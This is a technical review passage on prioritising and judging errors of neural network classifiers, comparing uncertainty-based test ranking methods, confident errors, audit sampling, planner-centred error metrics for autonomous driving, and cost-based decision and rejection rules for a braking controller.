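Sorting by uncertainty leaves the classifier's confident errors until last, whichever softmax score is used. Suppose a pool holds 100,000 road images. The classifier is unsure about 20,000 of them and gets 20% of those wrong, which makes 4,000 errors. It is confident about the other 80,000 and gets 1% wrong, which makes 800 more. Suppose also that the sort places every error in the unsure group ahead of the correct predictions, while the confident group is in random order. AUROC is then 0.90, which is very good. But with a budget of 5,000 labels, the annotators find all 4,000 unsure errors, use the remaining 1,000 labels on unsure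 predictions that were right, and see none of the 800 confident errors.

Those 800 may matter most, because a controller that relies on high scores will act on them. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a network can give a wrong class a high probability, but they defend DeepGini by arguing that it still finds many errors.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *FAST*, tried to bring such errors forward. They argue that some of a network's features contribute almost nothing to correct predictions of a class but can add a lot of confidence to wrong ones. Their method removes those features before computing the score:

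1. For each class, collect training images that the network classifies correctly with high confidence.
2. Set one feature at a time to zero and measure how much the average confidence in that class falls.
3. Mark the features with the smallest effect, typically 3% to 10% of them, as noise.
4. For each new image, zero the noisy features of its predicted class, rerun the remaining layers and compute DeepGini from the new softmax values.

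Suppose a background texture adds to the "vehicle" logit, but real vehicles are recognisable without it. FAST would zero that feature. The classifier would then be less confident about any image it had classified as "vehicle" mainly because of the texture, and that image would move up the list.

FAST raised the average APFD across eight networks from 82.95 to 85.43 on clean images and from 71.18 to 73.61 on corrupted ones. With small labelling budgets, it found about 14% more errors than plain uncertainty scores. It took about two extra minutes per 10,000 images, mostly to measure the features once. Removing too many features made the order worse, as did applying the method to early layers in some networks.

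These results are only indirect evidence that FAST recovers confident errors. APFD rises whenever errors move earlier in the ranking, wherever they started, and Chen and colleagues do not separately count the high-confidence errors that FAST recovered.

The improvement also failed to carry over to a later comparison. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, tested FAST on six other networks, and the first author of FAST is one of the co-authors. They also introduced their own method, DuFP, which estimates how densely the training examples of each class fill the space around an input's features. An input moves up the list if another class is nearly as plausible as the predicted one, or if few training examples of the predicted class lie nearby. (CANARY also looks for features that are unusual for the predicted class.) These are the APFD values on clean data:

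| Dataset | DeepGini | FAST | DuFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 83.7 | 82.0 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2 | 76.8 | 78.8 |
| House numbers | 88.7 | 86.6 | 90.9 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 86.9 | 80.6 | 87.4 |
| News articles | 85.1 | 84.8 | 86.3 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 90.7 | 90.4 | 95.6 |

FAST was worse than DeepGini on all six. On corrupted data, it was better on three and worse on three. Its settings may be the cause, since Chen and colleagues found that the best share of features to remove varies between networks. An engineer with an unlabelled pool can't tune that share without labelling some errors first.

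DuFP ranked first or second in all 18 clean, corrupted and adversarial settings. On clean data, it beat the best softmax score by 0.4 to 4.8 points. The other recent methods did not consistently beat softmax scores, much as Weiss and Tonella had found four years earlier.

Adversarial images had the opposite effect from the one in Feng and colleagues' tests. On house numbers, where half the pool was adversarial, DeepGini scored 50.3, no better than a random order, and DuFP scored 65.8. Some of the attacks probably continued until the network was confident in the wrong label. Testing on adversarial images can therefore make uncertainty scores look better than they are or make them fail, depending on when the attack stops.

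*Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) compares a network's predictions at several checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. An input whose prediction varies between checkpoints ranks higher, even if the final network is confident. The method cannot catch an error if the network made the same wrong prediction at every checkpoint.

### Searching for unknown unknowns

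Researchers outside software testing call confident errors "unknown unknowns", because nothing in the model's output suggests that it might be wrong. In *Beat the Machine* (2015), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to search the web for pages that a classifier of offensive content would get wrong, and paid them more when the classifier was confident in its mistake. People can use knowledge that the network lacks. For the braking system, they might think of a cow lying down or half hidden by a gate. But a list of such cases does not show how often they occur on the road.

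In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues searched a pool of unlabelled inputs for confident errors. They assumed that these errors cluster because they come from gaps in the training data. For example, if all the dogs in the training images are black and all the cats are white or brown, the network may confidently label every white dog a cat. Their method divides the confident predictions into groups of similar inputs. A person labels a few inputs from each group, and the method then selects more from the groups where errors turn up. It still samples the other groups occasionally in case the first few labels were misleading. If confident errors were scattered evenly, the grouping would be no better than picking inputs at random.

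### A random audit of confident predictions

Picking at random has an advantage over all these methods because it does not assume where the errors are. An engineer can set aside part of the labelling budget to check a random sample of confident predictions and count the errors.

If the error rate in the confident group is p, the chance that n random labels reveal no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05, so

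$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Error rate to rule out | Labels needed if none reveals an error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the pool hardly matters as long as the pool is much larger than the sample. Finding errors raises the number of labels needed. An audit that finds one error needs 473 labels to rule out an error rate of 1%. If an audit with 299 labels finds three errors, error rates up to about 2.6% remain plausible.

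In the pool of 100,000 images, labelling 299 random images from the confident group would find three of the 800 errors on average, and at least one with a probability of 95%. This is a good way to discover that such errors exist, though it collects few of them, and the ones it finds may suggest where to look for more. Even if the audit finds no errors, the error rate could still be just under 1%, which in a group of 80,000 is almost 800 errors and could be far too many for a braking system.

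The human labels must have a lower error rate than the one the audit is testing for. If annotators mislabel 1% of images, the audit will show an error rate of about 1% even when the classifier makes no errors, so a second person should check each apparent error. The result applies only to images like those in the pool, so an audit of summer recordings does not rule out confident errors in snow.

### Finding errors and estimating their number

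A sample that is good for finding errors can be bad for estimating how common they are. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, tested selection methods for both purposes on 17 language models fine-tuned to classify computer code. The tasks were to detect pairs of code samples that do the same thing, security flaws, and maintenance problems. Each method could choose 200 examples to be labelled.

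On the first task, a random sample found about 41 errors, while a sample weighted towards examples with higher entropy found about 92. Dividing the examples into groups by their score and sampling at random within each group gave the best estimates of accuracy. With confidence as the score, this method had a typical estimation error of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the plain random sample and 9.1 for the entropy-weighted sample, but it found only about 42 errors.

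The best score for finding errors varied by task. For maintenance problems, a method guided by surprise adequacy found about 126 errors, compared with about 102 for the best confidence-based method and 80 for a random sample. For security flaws, the softmax scores did best, finding about 95 errors. The finding that simple scores are enough for images therefore holds only partly for code.

Random sampling within groups can combine an audit with an efficient estimate. The most precise way to divide a labelling budget, known as Neyman allocation, gives each group a share proportional to

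$$N_h \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

where N_h is the size of group h and p_h its error rate. In the road-image pool, this is 20,000 × 0.4 = 8,000 for the unsure group and 80,000 × 0.0995 = 7,960 for the confident one. The budget should therefore be split almost equally. With 500 labels in each group, the standard error of the estimated overall error rate is about 0.50 percentage points. A plain random sample would need about 1,800 labels to match that.

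The error rates are unknown at the start, so an engineer has to guess them from a score. For models that write out their answers, *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. A second model supplies the signal for dividing the labels. The method's estimates were consistently closer to the true performance than those from uniform random samples, but it only works when a program can reduce the answers to a standard form. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* that the second model can be smaller than the one being tested, and that inputs can be chosen well without first running the tested model on the whole pool.

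## Judging which misclassifications are worst

After annotators label a pool of inputs, an engineer has a list of known errors and rarely has time to study them all. DeepGini and similar scores rank the least confident predictions first because those are the most likely to be wrong. That reason does not apply to a list that contains only errors, and Dreossi and colleagues proposed the opposite order, with the most confident errors first.

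The two orders are consistent. The expected harm from a prediction is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the harm it does if wrong. Before labelling, confidence helps estimate that chance. After labelling, the chance is 1 for every error on the list, so confidence is useful only if it helps estimate the harm.

### The argument for starting with confident errors

Dreossi and colleagues do not explain why a confident error is more egregious, but their run-time proposal suggests an argument with three premises:

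- Downstream components act on confident outputs.
- They hedge on doubtful outputs, for example by slowing down or alerting the driver.
- Harm comes from acting on a wrong output.

If all of this is true, the controller accelerates or brakes directly in response to a wrong label with 0.99 confidence, but takes a precaution that limits the damage when the confidence is 0.51. Confident errors may also be more useful for fixing the classifier, however the controller responds to them. An error at 0.51 on a blurred image may only mean that the image is ambiguous, but an error at 0.99 on a clear image suggests a gap in the training data.

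The braking system in the driving simulator ignores the confidence score, so missing a cow at 0.51 is as dangerous as missing it at 0.99. Object detectors, which locate several objects in one image, often use the score only to decide which detections to keep. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Pham Cong and Luong (2026) set the threshold for keeping a detection at 0.25. Their braking controller then worked from the positions of the remaining objects, so a falsely detected bus would have had the same effect at 0.26 as at 0.99.

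A confident error can also be harmless. In *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023) give the example of a car that fails to detect another vehicle but was never going to drive into its path. They consider the risk low "regardless of how egregious the perception failure is".

But hedging can be dangerous. If a lorry is following closely and the system brakes hard whenever it is unsure, a label at 0.51 confidence could cause a crash that the same label at 0.99 would not, whether or not the label is correct. Even where a fallback manoeuvre is safe, Antonante and colleagues argue that perception fails too often for a car to perform one every time.

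### Errors in the reference labels

Some apparent errors are correct predictions that disagree with a wrong reference label. Sorting by confidence tends to bring these to the top, because a network that has learned a class well will be confident in the right answer.

In *CropCop*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) found such conflicts while building a classifier that sorts plant photographs into 120 classes, such as particular diseases and healthy leaves. Their source images included 17 confirmed links between matching images with different labels. A classifier that gives both copies the same label will be marked wrong on at least one of them, however good it is. Ahmed and Abbas set aside 34 images from groups whose conflicts they could not resolve.

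But a label can be correct even when a model disagrees with it. Ahmed and Abbas later used a network's features to help select 180 suspicious images for human review. The reviewers kept 137, deleted 43 that were black or badly distorted, and relabelled none. Earlier cleaning had removed the known conflicts, so the result may not apply to a less carefully prepared dataset. No record survives of how many reviewers took part or whether they worked independently. Still, the result suggests that someone should look at the image before changing the label or the network.

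For object detectors, the rule for matching detections to real objects can also create errors. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) accepts a match if the detection's centre is within 2 metres of the object's centre. A detection 2.1 metres off therefore counts as both a missed object and a phantom, although a real planner might handle it easily.

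### How many errors count as confident

The number of high-confidence errors depends heavily on the threshold. The final version of CropCop, which Ahmed and Abbas compressed for use on phones, misclassified 252 of 16,363 test images:

| Confidence above | Errors | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 82 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 18 | 7% |
| 0.999 | 0 | 0% |

With a threshold of 0.999, a developer could truthfully report that the classifier made no high-confidence errors. Raising the temperature can also remove an error from the list without changing the prediction. In a two-class problem, raising it from 1 to 2 lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.91.

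Counting by rank avoids most of this. Ahmed and Abbas used separate validation images to choose a threshold meant to accept 80% of predictions. On the test images, it accepted 79.7% of predictions, and 99.68% of those were correct, which leaves about 42 errors. So one in six of the classifier's errors was among the most confident 80% of its predictions. A looser threshold that accepted 94.8% let through only about nine more errors.

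None of these counts measures the consequences of an error. Most of CropCop's errors confused two conditions of the same crop. Such an error may not matter if both conditions need the same treatment, but a farmer could lose the harvest if the treatments differ.

### Finding the errors that can cause a crash

Simulating the whole system can reveal whether an error causes a crash. The difficulty is the number of possible inputs, since a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1.8 million different values. Dreossi and colleagues developed compositional falsification to narrow the search. Falsification means looking for a situation that breaks a stated requirement, and the compositional version analyses the classifier and the rest of the system separately before putting them back together:

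1. **Optimistic analysis.** Replace the classifier with one that is always right, and find the starting conditions from which the system meets the requirement.
2. **Pessimistic analysis.** Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. **Region of uncertainty.** Keep the starting conditions that are safe in the optimistic analysis but unsafe in the pessimistic one.
4. **Image search.** Generate images that match this region and find the ones that the real classifier gets wrong.
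5. **Full simulation.** Run the complete system with those errors and see whether it breaks the requirement.

If U⁺ and U⁻ are the sets of safe starting conditions in the two analyses, the region of uncertainty is

$$U_{ROU} = U^{+} \setminus U^{-}$$

Outside this region, there is no need to study the classifier. If the car crashes even with perfect classification, something else is at fault, and if it stays safe even when every label is wrong, classifier errors can do no harm. (This assumes that a classifier that is always wrong is the worst possible one. A label that flickered between right and wrong might conceivably confuse a controller more.)

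Dreossi and colleagues applied the method to the version of the braking system that has radar. The requirement was that the system's car, starting at up to 40 miles per hour, should not hit a stationary car up to 60 metres ahead. The search concentrated on distances beyond the radar's range. The images varied in brightness and in the stationary car's distance and sideways position. The table shows six starting conditions in which AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, failed to recognise the car. Robustness is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative otherwise.

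| Starting speed | Starting distance | Robustness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | collision |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 | no collision |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 | no collision |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 | no collision |

The classifier made the same kind of mistake in all six cases, but only three ended in a collision. The misclassification seems to have caused those collisions. When Dreossi and colleagues moved the leading car sideways, to where AlexNet should recognise it, robustness rose to 9.09 for the run starting at 27 mph and to 12.41 for the run starting at 31 mph.

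No simple rule separates the harmful errors from the harmless ones. The car that started 35 metres away would have reached the obstacle in 3.3 seconds at its starting speed, sooner than in any of the three collisions, but it stopped in time. Sorting these errors by distance or by time to impact would have put a harmless one first.

The 2018 paper contrasts two images that another network, Inception-v3, misclassified. In one, the car ahead is too far away to be a hazard. In the other, it is close and slightly on the wrong side of the road. In the later journal version, Dreossi and colleagues label the distant car "not of concern" and the near one a potential hazard. But misclassifying a near car is not always the more important error. In the radar version, Inception-v3 misclassified a car 4.88 metres away, but the system does not use the classifier at that range. From that distance, the braking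 system failed at any starting speed from 4 to 40 mph, whether or not the network recognised the car.

The method finds errors that can cause a crash but does not estimate how often they will occur on real roads. The AlexNet search also covered only three properties of a single desert road scene.

### Ordering errors by confidence, by cost and by both

Suppose a classifier for a braking system has made five errors. The table rates the harm, on an arbitrary scale, if the system acts on each label. The last column is for a controller that slows down whenever confidence is below 0.9. Slowing down reduces the harm of missing a cow by 90%.

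| Error | Confidence | Cost | Confidence × cost | Cost with slowing below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: missed cow, 300 m ahead | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| B: missed cow, in daylight | 0.96 | 60 | 57.6 | 60 |
| C: shadow labelled "cow" | 0.93 | 20 | 18.6 | 20 |
| D: missed cow, at dusk | 0.80 | 90 | 72.0 | 9 |
| E: missed cow, in fog | 0.55 | 100 | 55.0 | 10 |

Each column gives a different order:

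| Sorted by | Order |
|---|---|
| Confidence | A, B, C, D, E |
| Cost | E, D, B, C, A |
| Confidence × cost | D, B, E, C, A |
| Cost with slowing below 0.9 | B, C, E, D, A |

If the controller ignores the score, as in the simulator, the engineer should sort the errors by cost. If the controller slows down when the score is below 0.9, the last order is right. That order puts two confident errors, B and C, first, broadly in line with the argument for confident errors, but it puts the most confident error last because that error hardly matters.

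Multiplying confidence by severity is a stopgap for when nobody knows how the controller will use the confidence score. An error made at 0.55 confidence then counts for 55% of its full severity, but few real controllers would respond in proportion to confidence. When choosing what to repair, an engineer should also multiply the severity of each kind of error by how often it occurs.

### Measuring errors by their effect on a planner

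In practice, someone has to supply the costs. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, obtain a substitute from a planner, the component that decides where the car should go. They trained a network to predict where a car will be at each moment over the next four seconds, given a map and the surrounding objects. Its output is a probability for every 30-centimetre square around the car. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how far the two predictions differ:

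$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{t} \sum_{x} p_t(x) \log \frac{p_t(x)}{q_t(x)}$$

Here p_t(x) is the predicted probability of being in square x at time t given the true objects, and q_t(x) is the same probability given the detected objects. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and PKL stands for planning KL-divergence. Perfect detection gives a PKL of 0.

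For simplicity, suppose the planner can only drive on or stop, and gives these options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 when it has the true objects. A phantom car directly ahead might change the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, a divergence of 1.76. A phantom car in a nearby parking space might change them only to 0.88 and 0.12, a divergence of 0.002.

Philion and colleagues found that missing a close or fast-moving vehicle raised PKL more than missing a distant or slow one. The standard nuScenes Detection Score, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it describes them, stayed roughly the same. A leading detector's worst error by PKL was a false detection just in front of the car, which made the truck ahead appear to be reversing. The best-scoring moment also contained false detections of pedestrians, but the car was waiting at a traffic light and they did not affect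 its plan.

Philion and colleagues also asked people which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, using 75 scenes in which PKL and the nuScenes score disagreed. People agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. However, some participants' comments suggested they had not fully understood the task, and the study recorded opinions about danger rather than crashes. PKL also measures how much the plan changes, not how much harm the change does, so a switch from one safe route to another would raise it.

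A direct test of driving was less favourable to planner-centred metrics. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 detectors into a complete driving system in the CARLA simulator. The nuScenes score tracked driving performance better than average precision did, an older measure of detection accuracy, and the researchers warned against relying only on planner-centred metrics. These metrics also depend on the choice of planner, so *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) recommends comparing scores only when they come from the same planner.

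Pham Cong and Luong measured the effect on decisions more directly. They ran the same detector on low- and high-resolution versions of an image and compared the losses from the resulting decisions. The extra resolution usually made no difference. With one braking controller on street recordings from the nuScenes dataset, it changed the loss in only 273 of 3,376 frames. Across their tests, 34% to 62% of the changes made the decision worse. In one frame where the decision got worse, the detector found a bus at high resolution that it had missed at low resolution, but the system misjudged the bus's position and braked hard even though the bus was outside the car's path. Pham Cong and Luong evaluated each decision separately, so their results do not measure how the effects would build up over a drive.

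Kaul and colleagues avoid the need for a planner by calculating how much braking each error would demand. For a missed object, they take the hardest braking needed at any moment. For a phantom, they first calculate the braking needed in each frame:

$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\, t_r)}$$

Here Δv is the speed at which the car approaches the phantom, R is the distance between them and t_r is the reaction time. A car travelling at 8 m/s towards a stationary phantom 25 m away, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, would need to brake at 1.4 m/s². Multiplying the average braking by the phantom's duration gives the total speed lost. One phantom never required braking above 1.6 m/s², but it lasted 19 seconds and the total speed lost was 7.2 m/s, or about 26 km/h.

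Duration can reverse a comparison between detectors. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT reported fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but AB3DMOT's would have caused about 50% more unnecessary braking in total.

Across two datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues set for critical errors. Counting all the rest as critical still overstates the danger. About 90% of the missed cars rated critical on nuScenes were outside the car's own path. They were counted because the test for a possible collision ignored lanes and allowed generously for how vehicles might move. A stricter test reduced the number of critical missed vehicles from 2,946 to 47, although it could overlook collisions that depend on a later manoeuvre. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to find failures to study, not to certify safety.

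Other metrics have the same aim. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe from unsafe detection errors, and *EPSM* (2025) combines the risks from errors in detecting objects and lanes.

All these measures need to know what was really there, which rules them out on the road. Antonante and colleagues instead compare the scene that the car perceives with plausible alternatives. If the radar detects an obstacle that the camera misses, for example, one alternative includes the obstacle. The risk is then

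$$P(B > \theta \mid A \leq \theta)$$

where A is the danger to the planned route in the perceived scene, B is the danger in the alternative and θ is the highest acceptable level. On 100 simulated failures, this method achieved twice the F1 score of the best existing one. It depends on another component to notice the failure, so an error that every sensor shares would escape it.

### Penalising confident errors during training

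Dreossi and colleagues also tried to prevent confident errors by changing how the network learns. They trained the cow classifier with a hinge loss:

$$\ell = \max\left(0,\; k + \max_{i \neq y} p_i - p_y\right)$$

Here p_y is the network's confidence in the true class, p_i is its confidence in another class and k is a constant. When k is negative, a wrong answer gives zero loss as long as p_i exceeds p_y by no more than |k|. With k = −0.1, confidences of 0.54 for the wrong class and 0.46 for the right one give zero loss, while 0.70 and 0.30 give a loss of 0.30.

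Dreossi and colleagues tested the resulting networks on the original test images and on counterexamples, images that the ordinarily trained network had misclassified.

| k | Accuracy on counterexamples | Accuracy on original images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| −0.05 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| −0.1 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| −0.25 | 0.77 | 0.51 |

They conclude that penalising confident errors improved accuracy on the counterexamples but reduced it on the original images, and they call the result very preliminary. The evidence is weak even for a preliminary result. For every value of k and on both sets of images, the log-loss (the average −log p for the true class) was between 0.68 and 0.70. A network that gives both classes a confidence of 0.5 for every image has a log-loss of −log 0.5, or 0.693, so the networks seem to have learned very little.

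The loss function may explain why. With two classes and k = −0.1, the loss is zero whenever the confidence in the true class is at least 0.45. A network can therefore get zero loss on every image by outputting 0.5 every time, without learning to recognise cows.

An accuracy of 0.89 on the counterexamples is compatible with this. If 89% of them were cows that the original network had missed, a network that always gave "cow" a confidence of 0.51 would score 0.89 on them and about 0.50 on a balanced test set. If the counterexamples came from the 200 images held out from training, there may also have been only about ten of them, because the original network was 95% accurate. A fairer test would use a larger set and compare the networks' confident errors at equal accuracy on ordinary images.

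Dreossi and colleagues then added the counterexamples to the training images and retrained the network, once with the ordinary loss and once with the hinge loss. Both versions reached about 92% accuracy. With either version, the simulated car still hit obstacles in difficult positions, but apparently at a lower speed, because the network detected the obstacle earlier and the car began to brake sooner.

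The researchers do not give the speeds, so the size of the benefit is unknown. It could be considerable, since the energy of an impact is proportional to the square of the speed. Hitting a cow at 9 metres per second instead of 12 involves 44% less energy. Both collisions are the same failure under a requirement that the car must never hit the obstacle, so engineers comparing two repairs should also record the impact speed.

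## Decision rules that use a confidence score

At run time, a controller has to choose an action without knowing whether the classifier's label is right. Decision theory offers several rules for this, but most need more information from the classifier than a label and a confidence score.

### What the classifier can pass on

Suppose a road-scene classifier has three classes: clear road, plastic bag and animal. It could pass on four kinds of output for two images:

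| Output | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Label | clear | clear |
| Label and score | clear, 0.90 | clear, 0.90 |
| All class probabilities | clear 0.90, bag 0.09, animal 0.01 | clear 0.90, bag 0.01, animal 0.09 |
| Set of labels with probability of at least 0.05 | clear, bag | clear, animal |

A car can safely drive over a bag but not into an animal, so image B calls for more caution. A controller that receives only the label and score cannot tell the two images apart. The set distinguishes them but does not show how likely the animal is, since probabilities of 0.06 and 0.45 would give the same set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about sets in general and notes that the full probabilities, if correct, are the most useful signal for a decision-maker with no other information.

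### The least-expected-cost rule

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a table of costs for every combination of predicted and true class, and predicts the class with the lowest expected cost. The same rule works for actions:

$$\text{expected cost of action } a = \sum_{y} p_y \, C(a, y)$$

Here p_y is the probability of class y, and C(a, y) is the cost of action a when the true class is y.

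For the braking system, let a needless brake cost 1, a missed obstacle 50 and a correct decision nothing. If p is the probability of an obstacle, driving on has an expected cost of 50p and braking has an expected cost of 1 − p. Braking is cheaper when

$$50p > 1 - p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{1}{51} \approx 0.0196$$

If the classifier is 97% confident that there is no obstacle, the probability of an obstacle, p, is 0.03. Driving on then has an expected loss of 1.5 and braking has one of 0.97, so the car should brake. Whenever p is between 1/51 and 1/2, the car should brake even though the classifier's label is "no obstacle".

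The threshold for braking depends on how much harm each kind of error causes. If the harm of a collision grows with the square of the speed, halving the speed reduces the harm of a miss from 50 to 12.5 and raises the threshold to 1/13.5, or 7.4%, so the same image no longer justifies braking.

A car that braked fully at every 3% chance of an obstacle would be unpleasant to ride in. A milder action can help:

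| Action | Cost if clear | Cost if obstacle | Expected cost at p = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 50 | 1.50 |
| Slow down | 0.2 | 15 | 0.64 |
| Brake | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |

With these costs, the car should drive on below 0.6%, slow down between 0.6% and 5.1%, and brake above that. (Researchers have tried graded speed control on a real car, as the next section describes.)

### Chow's rule for withholding a label

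Sometimes the cheapest choice is to give no label and let someone or something else decide. Chow (1957) worked on a machine that reads printed characters, and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Let a wrong label cost 1, a right one nothing and a rejection c. Accepting the most likely label, with probability p_max, has an expected cost of 1 − p_max, so the system should reject when

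$$1 - p_{\max} > c, \quad \text{or} \quad p_{\max} < 1 - c$$

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two classes and c = 0.2. The system accepts the positive label when its probability is above 0.8, accepts the negative label when it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the estimates only have to fall on the correct side of each threshold.

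Chow's later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), shows that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds. This works because the predictions at the edge of rejection all have an error probability of about c, the threshold. If lowering c from 0.20 to 0.19 makes the system reject another 1% of inputs, about 19.5% of those would have been errors, so the error rate falls by about 0.195 percentage points. In principle, an engineer could estimate a system's error rate this way without labels, provided the probabilities are right.

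A classifier's estimated probabilities often contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) finds that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off in that case, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This would help a network that is overconfident about only some of its classes.

Chow's rule in this form also assumes that all errors are equally bad. In the braking example, if handing over to a fallback has a loss of 0.4, it is the best option when both 50p and 1 − p exceed 0.4, that is, when p is between 0.008 and 0.6. The system should therefore hand over an image labelled "no obstacle" with 99% confidence but act on the label "obstacle" at 65%. A rule that withholds the least confident predictions cannot make both choices, because it would withhold the 65% prediction before the 99% one.

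### Handing over to a simpler controller

Withholding a label helps only if something else can act safely. In a common design that control engineers call a Simplex architecture, a monitor switches between a complex controller, which drives the car most of the time, and a simpler, thoroughly checked backup. The backup may do no more than use radar to stop the car in its lane.

The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still prevent a crash. For a car at speed v that takes t seconds to start braking and then slows at a rate a, the stopping distance is

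$$v t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) needs 30 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay. That is the full range of the radar in the original braking example, so a fallback that relied on this radar could not stop a faster car before it hit a stationary obstacle.

The classifier can be wrong even when its score is high, so the monitor should also switch controllers based on measurements that do not depend on the classifier, such as the radar distance. If the score stays close to the threshold, the monitor could switch back and forth between the two controllers many times a second. Engineers can prevent this by requiring a higher score to return to the complex controller than to stay with it.

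The cost of handing over also depends on the traffic behind the car, so a fixed c is only a rough approximation.

### What miscalibration costs

The least-expected-cost rule treats the stated probability as true. The table shows what happens to the braking system when it isn't:

| Stated probability of an obstacle | True frequency | Action chosen | Average cost | Cost of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
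| 0.01 | 0.03 | drive on | 1.50 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | drive on | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | brake | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the first row, the controller calculates an expected cost of 0.5 for driving on and 0.99 for braking, so it drives on. The true average costs are 1.5 for driving on and 0.97 for braking, so an error of 0.02 in the probability adds 0.53 to the average cost per image. In the last row, an error of 0.30 adds nothing, because the estimated and true probabilities are both above the threshold.

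Expected calibration error (ECE) would weight the harmless error 15 times as heavily as the costly one. Hullman and colleagues explain that when costs are bounded, ECE gives only a loose upper limit on the loss from trusting miscalibrated probabilities.

Even when confidence in the top label is well calibrated, it can understate the risk of acting on a particular label. Suppose a classifier gives 300 images a confidence of 0.99. It labels 200 of them "obstacle" and is always right, and labels 100 "no obstacle" and is right 97 times. It is right on 297 of the 300 images, or 99%, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But the controller drives on at all 100 images labelled "no obstacle", and 3% of them contain an obstacle, compared with the 1% that the confidence implies.

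### Calibration for the decisions at hand

The strongest remedy is distribution calibration, which requires that among all inputs given the same list of class probabilities, each class occurs with a frequency equal to its predicted probability. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues note in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) that a decision-maker can then get the best average result by treating each forecast as true. However, the number of possible lists can grow exponentially with the number of classes, and so can the amount of data needed to check them.

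Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed a weaker requirement called decision calibration. For every cost function ℓ and decision rule δ in a chosen collection, it requires

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\hat{Y}, \delta(\hat{p}))\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat{p}))\right]$$

Here p̂ is the list of predicted probabilities, Y is the true label and Ŷ is a label drawn at random from p̂. The left side is the cost the decision-maker expects, and the right side is the actual average cost. If the collection contains the best rule for each of its cost functions, the decision-maker knows the average cost in advance and could not lower it by using a rule designed for another cost function in the collection.

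*Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) explains that predictions need to be right on average among the inputs that lead to the same action, rather than among those that receive the same prediction.

For example, suppose half the images get an obstacle probability of 0.005 when the true frequency is 0.015, and the other half get 0.015 when the true frequency is 0.005. The controller drives on in both cases. The predicted probabilities and true frequencies both average 0.01, so the expected and actual costs are both 0.5, and the errors do no harm. But if the cost of a missed obstacle rises to 100, the threshold falls to 1/101, which is between the two predictions. The controller then drives on for the riskier images and brakes for the safer ones. The guarantee covers only the costs that the engineer included.

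Zhao and colleagues proved that ordinary calibration of the top label's confidence is exactly decision calibration for Chow's problem, in which all errors cost the same and the system may answer or abstain. That explains why it was not enough for braking. They also showed that decision calibration for every cost function with a limited number of actions needs only a polynomial number of examples. Their method repeats two steps:

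1. Find the way of assigning predictions to actions that gives the largest gaps between average predicted probabilities and actual class frequencies.
2. Shift the predictions for each action by its average gap.

One experiment used a dataset of skin lesions, a classifier with about 90% accuracy, 500 randomly generated cost functions and three possible actions. Within about five rounds, the method narrowed the gap between expected and actual cost further than temperature scaling had, and accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. The decisions improved only slightly, so the main benefit was a more accurate estimate of their cost. The method helped less on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

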